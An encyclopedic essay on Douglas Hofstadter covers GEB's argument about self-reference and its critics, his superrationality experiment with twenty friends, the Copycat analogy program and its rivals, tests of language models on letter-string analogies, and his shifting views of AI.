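The results about MU and G are theorems. The account of meaning is a philosophical position, and the step from Gödel's sentence to the self is an analogy. Gödel's proof needs exact rules and an exact code, and nobody has written down either for a brain. The theorem also implies nothing about experience. Hofstadter himself describes the book as slowly building up an analogy, but in the preface he goes further and suggests that a formal system with such a loop "acquires a self". That is a very loose use of the word, since TNT perceives nothing and does nothing with G.

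The philosopher J. R. Lucas had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same theorem. He argued that minds are not machines, because for any machine that proves theorems, a human can see that the machine's own version of G is true. Hofstadter replied that people have limits too. Someone who keeps adding new versions of G to a system needs ever more complicated ways to describe the result, and since no fixed method covers them all, they eventually lose track too. Lucas's argument also assumes that the human knows the system is consistent, but for a complicated system, that may be as hard to know as anything the machine cannot prove.

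### Reception and restatement

Scott Kim, who spent much time with Hofstadter while he was finishing GEB, summarized the book in the "Strange Loop Gazette" and sent it to Martin Gardner, who wrote Scientific American's column on recreational mathematics. Gardner devoted his July 1979 column to an enthusiastic review. Hofstadter considers the review pivotal to the book's success, which included a Pulitzer Prize.

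The New York Review of Books published a more mixed review in December 1979. Its reviewer admired the explanation of Gödel's proof and found the book "exhilarating, challenging, valuable, and frustrating", but objected mainly to the links between subjects. Hofstadter notes, for example, that the initials of Achilles, the Tortoise and the Crab match three of the four bases of DNA, which the reviewer considered only a pun. The book presents Bach almost entirely through the formal tricks of his canons and fugues, which leaves out most of what distinguishes him from lesser composers who used similar tricks. Even the central parallels between Gödel's proof, the cell and the mind struck the reviewer as "more assertive than convincing". To establish them, Hofstadter would need a theory of meaning that went beyond matching one structure to another. The criticism is fair, because two things can share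 a structure without sharing the property that matters, and the argument about the self depends on the match being more than formal.

Hofstadter was more troubled by readers who did not notice that the book had an argument. He opens the 1999 preface by complaining that, for several weeks, the New York Times bestseller list summarized GEB as claiming that "reality is a system of interconnected braids". Bookstores shelved it under religion and the occult. Many readers, including admirers, thought its point was that mathematics, art and music are fundamentally the same. Hofstadter himself says it tries to explain how "animate beings can come out of inanimate matter".

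He made the case again in "I Am a Strange Loop" (2007), with fewer digressions. He compares the brain with a video camera pointed at the screen that shows its own picture. The camera produces an endless corridor of screens within screens, but no self. A brain also receives images, but it abstracts from them and arranges the results into symbols, as Scientific American's *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind* explains. Hofstadter thinks the loop has to run through symbols to produce an "I". The book also deals with his grief for his wife, Carol. He argues that if a self is a pattern, people who know each other well carry coarse copies of each other's patterns, and so something of Carol's self survived in him.

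According to *Douglas Richard Hofstadter et les brins d’une guirlande éternelle* (2026), a French-language chapter on Hofstadter, Gardner, who had done so much for GEB, valued its reflections on memory and intelligence but thought it left the mystery of self-awareness untouched. Hofstadter still maintains that the book explains "quite clearly" what consciousness and the "I" are, as he told the science writer John Horgan in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025).

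### Aaronson's objection

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read GEB when young and, like many others, concluded that self-reference would be central to intelligence and therefore to AI. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a blog post of September 2026, he argues that events have refuted this, because AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and nobody had to design self-reference into them. They learned to discuss themselves in the same training that taught them to discuss plate tectonics. Aaronson sets aside the instructions that tell a model its role, since it can behave intelligently without them. He also doesn't count the fact that a model's output becomes part of its next input, which he regards as mere feedback. In his view, the old ideas that turned out to be right were about prediction and compression.

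Aaronson himself raises one reply, that a strange loop might emerge in these systems without anyone building it in, and that GEB never said engineers would have to. The reply is stronger than he allows, because the book's main example is a system whose designers tried to keep self-reference out. But if loops appear by themselves in any sufficiently powerful system, the idea gives little guidance on how to build such a system. Aaronson also doubts that anyone who had not grown up on GEB would find the idea useful for thinking about language models.

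GEB was about selves as well as intelligence. Success at intellectual tasks does not show whether a system has a self or what a self consists of, and Aaronson accepts that Hofstadter could be right that consciousness has something to do with self-reference. In 1979, however, the New York Review of Books understood Hofstadter to mean that intelligence would be impossible without some ability to refer back to one's own mental activity. It is still unclear whether today's models have that ability or can only talk as if they did, but the idea has failed as a claim about what designers would have to build in.

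### "Metamagical Themas"

Hofstadter began sharing Gardner's column in January 1981, took it over the following year and gave it up in July 1983, after 25 columns. His title, "Metamagical Themas", is an anagram of Gardner's, "Mathematical Games". He wrote about Rubik's Cube, Chopin, self-referential sentences and the programming language Lisp. *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (May 1981) is a dialogue in the manner of GEB, in which three students argue about whether a simulated hurricane or a simulated thought is real. Another column introduced Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which players move by changing the rules.

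A column on default assumptions dealt with sexist language and the habit of picturing a man when a sentence does not specify the person's sex. Hofstadter followed it with a satire, "A Person Paper on Purity in Language", set in a world where English marks race the way real English marks sex. Its narrator defends "white" as the natural word for everyone.

In May 1983 Hofstadter wrote about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* describes tournaments in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the game repeatedly. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's previous move. This strategy relied on later rounds to reward or punish the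 opponent, and Hofstadter wanted to know what a rational player should do when there is only one round.

### Twenty friends and one dilemma

He put the question to twenty friends by special delivery, with prize money from Scientific American. The column appeared in June 1983, and he reprinted it with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Each friend had to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and the answer counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Each pair of players earned the following amounts:

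| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| You choose C | $3 each | You get $0, the other gets $5 |
| You choose D | You get $5, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected, while a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter told his friends to maximize their own winnings, not to try to beat the others.

Fourteen players defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Even the defectors got less than the $57 each player would have got if everyone had cooperated.

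Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, and he thought that some who did had the wrong reasons. Daniel Dennett cooperated, saying he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it. Charles Brenner, the friend who had taught Hofstadter to program, did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Gardner defected with a sigh, and Axelrod without qualms. Scott Buresh felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed that he was typical and correctly predicted six or seven cooperators. He defected because that paid better against such a group.

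Hofstadter thought Buresh's reasoning was missing a step. If the dilemma has a rational answer, every rational player in the same position must reach it, just as everyone who correctly divides 507 by 13 gets 39. Twenty such players must therefore all choose C and get $57 each, or all choose D and get $19 each. Each prefers $57, so each should choose C. Hofstadter called players who reason this way, and who count on one another to do so, superrational.

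The argument does not require one player's choice to influence another's. Hofstadter asks the reader to imagine that the other players' answers are already in sealed envelopes on the table. Someone who corrects an error in the division does not change those answers, but does get a better idea of what they are. He believed the same was true of choosing between C and D.

Superrational players can act differently as long as they use the same method. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything unless exactly one person sends a telegram. They all lose if they all make the same choice, so the superrational solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. The chance of exactly one telegram is then about 38 percent, which gives each player just under a 2 percent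 chance of winning.

Standard game theory recommends D in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that k of the other nineteen players cooperate. Choosing C earns 3k dollars, while choosing D earns 5k from the cooperators and 19 − k from the defectors, or 4k + 19 altogether. D is better by k + 19 dollars whatever the others do, and since nobody's choice affects anyone else's, there is no reason to choose C. Game theorists can accept that all rational players will choose alike and still conclude that they will all choose D.

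Hofstadter and game theorists disagree about whether a player should compare $57 with $19 at all. Game theorists hold that a single player cannot bring about either result and controls only their own choice. Hofstadter thinks that the player's own reasoning is evidence of what the others will choose, and that ignoring it is a mistake. He agreed that anyone who takes the choices to be independent should defect. Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality and made his case through examples. A full theory would have to settle, among other things, how alike two players must be before the argument applies.

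Hofstadter's friends were evidently not alike enough, or did not trust one another to be. He regretted not stressing everyone's rationality more in his letter. But a postscript to the column describes a game by the logician Bob Wolf that shows how little doubt it takes to upset cooperation, even without a temptation to cheat. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining is the best choice for anyone who is sure the others will refrain. But if each of the other nineteen has a 12 percent chance of pushing, the chance that all of them refrain is only about 9 percent. Refraining is then worth about $88 on average, less than the $100 for pushing. Hofstadter worried that clever players would see this sooner than others, and that each would push because the rest could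 see it too.

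## Computer models of analogy at Indiana and Michigan

Hofstadter's computer models of analogy-making apply GEB's comparison of the brain to an ant colony. In each program, thousands of tiny processes run partly at random with no central control, and together they produce an analogy.

### The center and its microdomains

Hofstadter's research group, FARG, has been based at the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition (CRCC) since about the time he returned to Indiana in 1988. Hofstadter and Mitchell still listed Michigan departments as their address in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making* (1988), but Mitchell and Hofstadter's *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts* (1989) carries the center's name. According to the center's *FARG Research Overview*, the group began earlier, with two programs started in 1981, Jumbo for anagrams and Seek-Whence for number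 patterns, and with Copycat, started in 1983.

Melanie Mitchell, who built Copycat with Hofstadter, took her doctorate at Michigan in 1990 with him as her adviser, according to her *Curriculum Vita*. She later became a professor at the Santa Fe Institute. Although her degree is from Michigan, Indiana University lists her among the center's former doctoral students, along with Robert French, who wrote the program Tabletop, and Gary McGraw, who wrote the first part of Letter Spirit. The philosopher David Chalmers wrote his thesis there on consciousness. His book "The Conscious Mind" (1996) rejects the kind of reductive explanation that Hofstadter favors.

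The group's members want to understand human minds, not to make computers more capable, and they do not regard their work as AI research. They are delighted when a program makes a clumsy mistake.

Each program works in a microdomain, a small artificial world. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990), in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, compared this with ignoring friction in physics, which makes an effect easier to isolate. Copycat's world consists of short strings of letters. In one puzzle, aabc changes to aabd, and the task is to change ijkk "in the same way". Most people describe the first change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Applying that rule literally gives ijkl. But the two k's look like a unit, so it is tempting to change both and answer ijll. A few people also take account of the doubled a and match aa with kk. The strings then run in opposite directions,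 so c corresponds to i, and moving c forward in the alphabet corresponds to moving i back, which gives hjkk.

In the last two answers, one concept gives way to a related one: letter to group, rightmost to leftmost, successor to predecessor. Hofstadter calls this conceptual slippage and considers the ability to make the right slippages central to all thinking. In their chapter on Copycat in "Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies", Hofstadter and Mitchell explain that the successor relation stands for any relation between different things, such as "parent of" or "neighbor of", and that a sequence like abc stands for a family or a neighborhood. They gave Copycat no information about the sounds and shapes of letters, the words that letters spell, or arithmetical facts such as that t comes eleven letters after i.

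### How Copycat works

Copycat's permanent knowledge is a network of about 60 concepts called the Slipnet. It contains the 26 letters and more abstract concepts such as successor, leftmost, group and opposite. A concept's activation rises when the program finds an instance of the concept, spreads to neighboring concepts and then decays.

Links connect the concepts, and a shorter link makes a slippage between two concepts more likely. Each link has a label that is itself a concept, and the link shrinks when that concept becomes active during a run. "Opposite", for example, labels the links between left and right and between successor and predecessor, so activating it shortens both. Abstract concepts also stay active longer than single letters, which gives them a longer influence on the run.

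The puzzle is in the Workspace, where the program builds a description of it. At first the program has only each letter's identity, its neighbors, and whether it is at the end of a string. It then adds bonds between neighboring letters, combines letters into groups, and builds bridges between letters or groups that play similar roles in different strings.

Small pieces of code called codelets do all of this. One codelet might propose a bond between two letters, another might estimate how well the bond fits the existing structures, and a third might build it. The program keeps codelets in a pool and draws the next one at random, favoring the more urgent ones. If it always ran the most urgent codelet, it would never explore the less obvious readings of a puzzle. Active concepts also add codelets that search for more instances of those concepts.

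The temperature, a number from 0 to 100, controls how random the program's choices are. It is high when the program has built little coherent structure and falls as the parts begin to fit together. Suppose one letter has twice the priority of another. At a middling temperature, a codelet is twice as likely to choose it. At a high temperature, the two letters are almost equally likely to be chosen, and at a low one, the higher-priority letter is chosen far more than twice as often. A run therefore starts with a broad search and increasingly favors the higher-priority options. If structures break up, the temperature rises and the search widens again.

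### From xyz to wyz

In one of Hofstadter and Mitchell's letter puzzles, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change xyz in the same way. Many people answer xya, as if the alphabet were a circle. Hofstadter and Mitchell ruled this out by giving z no successor, so the solver has to see the puzzle another way. They followed one run of their program from beginning to end.

The temperature starts at 100. Codelets connect a and b in abc to the same letters in abd and identify the change from c to d. This activates the concept of successor, so codelets find more successor relations in both strings. They also build a bridge between c and z, the rightmost letters of their strings. The temperature falls to 76 and then to 71. The program groups abc as a sequence that rises from left to right, forms the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor", and groups xyz in the same way as abc.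 Every letter now has a counterpart, and the temperature is close to zero.

Then the rule fails, because z has no successor. The temperature jumps back to 100 and structures start to break. Since z caused the failure, its concept becomes highly active. Activation spreads to the concept "last in the alphabet" and from there to "first in the alphabet". A bridge between a and z is now possible, although it requires two slippages, from leftmost to rightmost and from first to last. In most runs, codelets never build this bridge or soon destroy it, but in this run it survives.

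With a matched to z, codelets regroup xyz as a sequence running backward through the alphabet from right to left. The temperature drops to 60 and keeps falling. Because rightmost has slipped to leftmost and successor to predecessor, the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", and the program answers wyz. The answer is elegant because abc starts at one end of the alphabet and xyz finishes at the other, and in both strings the letter farthest from that end of the alphabet moves one step farther away.

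Other runs produce other answers, depending on the rule and the slippages:

| Answer | Rule applied to xyz |
|---|---|
| xyd | Replace the rightmost letter by d |
| wyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor |
| yyz | Replace the leftmost letter by its successor |
| xyz | Replace every c by d |

The rule that produces xyd describes the change from c to d more literally. It works on any string, so it does not matter that z has no successor.

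In 1989 Copycat rarely found wyz. Burns and Holyoak (1994) report in *Competing Models of Analogy* that by the time of Mitchell's 1993 book on Copycat, the program's most common answer was xyd and its second most common was wyz. People who are not allowed to answer xya give wyz most often. Copycat's answers matched people's more closely when the string to change was kji. Over more than a thousand runs, its most common answers were kjh, kjj and lji, which were also the most common among college students.

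Mitchell and Hofstadter also ran the program about 650 times on mrrjjj. The most common answer was mrrkkk, which replaces the last group of letters with the next letter. A subtler answer, mrrjjjj, comes from reading the string as groups of one, two and three letters and lengthening the last group. The average final temperature was 14 for mrrjjjj and 42 for mrrkkk. A low final temperature indicates a coherent reading, so by the program's own measure mrrjjjj was the better answer, although the program found it less often.

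Mitchell and Hofstadter did not intend the frequencies to match people's, because they were modeling mental flexibility in general, not how people handle letters. That is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to test, because if a mismatch like the one on xyz is not evidence against Copycat, the matches are not strong evidence for it.

### The later programs and books

Tabletop makes analogies between objects on a table. A person touches an object, and the program has to do "the same thing" from the other side. Letter Spirit designs lowercase alphabets on a small grid, aiming to give all 26 letters the same style. Metacat, which James Marshall built in the 1990s, adds a memory of earlier puzzles and a record of its own activity. Copycat has neither, so it can run into the same obstacle repeatedly without detecting the repetition.

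"Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies" (1995) argues that describing a situation and finding an analogy for it continually shape each other, rather than happening one after the other. "Surfaces and Essences" (2013) makes a wider claim without computer models. According to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *CRCC/FARG Publications*, the book argues that people make analogies many times per second, and that these analogies determine which words they use and guide them in unfamiliar situations.

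On this view, even recognizing an apple means making an analogy between it and earlier apples. The group draws no sharp line between the memory of a single event and a concept built from hundreds of them. This makes the claim that analogy is the core of thought more plausible, but partly because it defines analogy so broadly. It is still unclear whether the same mechanism recognizes apples and finds the deep analogies of physics.

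### Rival models

Hofstadter's former student French (2002), in *The computational modeling of analogy making*, judged Dedre Gentner's structure mapping to be the most influential theory of analogy. According to Gentner, a good analogy matches relations rather than the properties of single objects, and favors relations that form a connected system.

The Structure Mapping Engine (SME), a computer version of Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy, compares two situations that its users have written out as logical statements. Given the solar system and Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom, it matches the planets to the electrons and the sun to the nucleus. It then uses the solar system to fill a gap in the description of the atom, inferring that electric charge makes the electrons revolve.

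Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that the programmers had already done the hard part, which is deciding what to put in the statements. French asked what SME would have produced if the description of the atom had also included the gravity between the nucleus and the electron. Copycat builds its own descriptions while it looks for a match.

Forbus and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception*, replied that most of the specific arguments against SME were wrong and that "high-level perception" was too vague to be a technical proposal. They defended a separate matching process that works the same way in every subject, unlike Copycat, which could handle only letters.

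The objection about hand-coding applies to both sides. Hofstadter and Mitchell chose Copycat's concepts and ranked them by depth, according to which ones had seemed important in many situations. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) counts the hand-built network among the program's limits. Copycat describes each puzzle itself, but with concepts its designers picked for such puzzles.

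Burns and Holyoak tried a third model, ACME, on Copycat's puzzles. ACME builds a network of many possible matches, in which compatible matches strengthen each other and incompatible ones compete. For kji, the network had 421 units. ACME produced the common answers to kji and xyz, and an answer that some people give but that no published run of Copycat had produced. For most of these answers, however, Burns and Holyoak either chose in advance which matches to favor or removed part of the description, whereas Copycat has to make such choices during the run. The test therefore showed that ACME could express the answers, but not that it could find the way of seeing the puzzle that leads to each one.

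French listed scaling up as an open problem for the whole field. Hofstadter and Mitchell answered that they had designed Copycat's mechanisms to be general, with letters standing in for other subjects. The later programs partly support this claim, since the group applied similar principles to table settings, typefaces, visual puzzles, geometry and melodies. But each project took years, and the group never combined the results into one system with broader abilities.

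Most AI researchers chose problems that promised quicker results. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, told The Atlantic for its 2013 profile of Hofstadter that he thought Hofstadter was working on a really hard problem, and that he himself had wanted an easier one. Hofstadter told the magazine that he did not want to pass off a program's impressive behavior as intelligence. Norvig's choice was clearly better for building useful systems. That does not refute a model of human thought, but such a model needs evidence that human thought works the same way, and it is not much evidence that the program and people give similar answers to a few letter puzzles.

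### Language models and letter strings

Researchers have since given Copycat's kind of puzzle to large language models, which learn to predict text and have no hand-built network of concepts. Keith Holyoak, who had tested ACME, co-wrote *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on a new set of letter-string puzzles. GPT-3 did about as well as the students or better.

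One possible explanation was that GPT-3 had learned from similar puzzles in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore made small changes to the simplest puzzles, such as using an invented alphabet. They tested GPT-3 on 50 instances of each type, and its accuracy fell. It stayed above 20 percent for most types, but not for removing a repeated letter or sorting letters in the invented alphabet.

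Mitchell coauthored two further tests in 2024. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* used alphabets with some letters out of order. In one example, the alphabet begins a, b, c, h, so if aaa changes to bbb, ccc should change to hhh. People still did well on simple puzzles of this kind, while the GPT models' performance dropped sharply. On harder puzzles the contrast was smaller, because people struggled too.

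*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, each run 55 times. The puzzles used the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols, and the rules involved only repetition or moving one or two places. Children and adults easily applied what they knew to the unfamiliar lists, but the models did not.

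Holyoak and his coauthors replied to such criticism that a version of GPT-4 could solve altered puzzles when it could write and run code. They thought the earlier failures came from trouble counting through an unfamiliar alphabet, not from an inability to make analogies. All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so they do not show what current models can do.

For Copycat's purpose, how a system fails matters more than its score. A child who can find the next letter can also find the next symbol in a new list. A model that solves only the familiar version is probably not using the child's method, even when it gives the same answer. Copycat would not pass this test either. The order of the alphabet is built into its Slipnet, which learns nothing from one run to the next, so a programmer would have to rewire it for every new list. Language models also solve many of these puzzles without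 Copycat's mechanisms. People may still use something like those mechanisms, but Copycat's success with the puzzles is weak evidence that they do.

### Hofstadter's changing view of AI

In GEB, Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, he told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realized it did not.

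He nevertheless took forecasts of superhuman machines seriously enough to organize a symposium at Stanford in 2000 on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, also at Stanford, he was skeptical about the singularity, a predicted point at which machines far surpass human intelligence. But he wanted more scientists to examine the idea.

As late as June 2022, he argued in The Economist that GPT-3 was clueless because it gave confident answers to absurd questions. A year later, in his podcast interview with Amy Jo Kim, he said some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had always thought machines could in principle match human intelligence, but had considered this too distant to worry about. Now he feared they would soon surpass people. It also surprised him that deep thinking could come from networks that pass signals in only one direction,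 without the loops he had considered essential. He still criticized what the models wrote. In The Atlantic in July 2023, he objected to an essay GPT-4 had produced in his voice about why he wrote GEB, because it sounded nothing like him.
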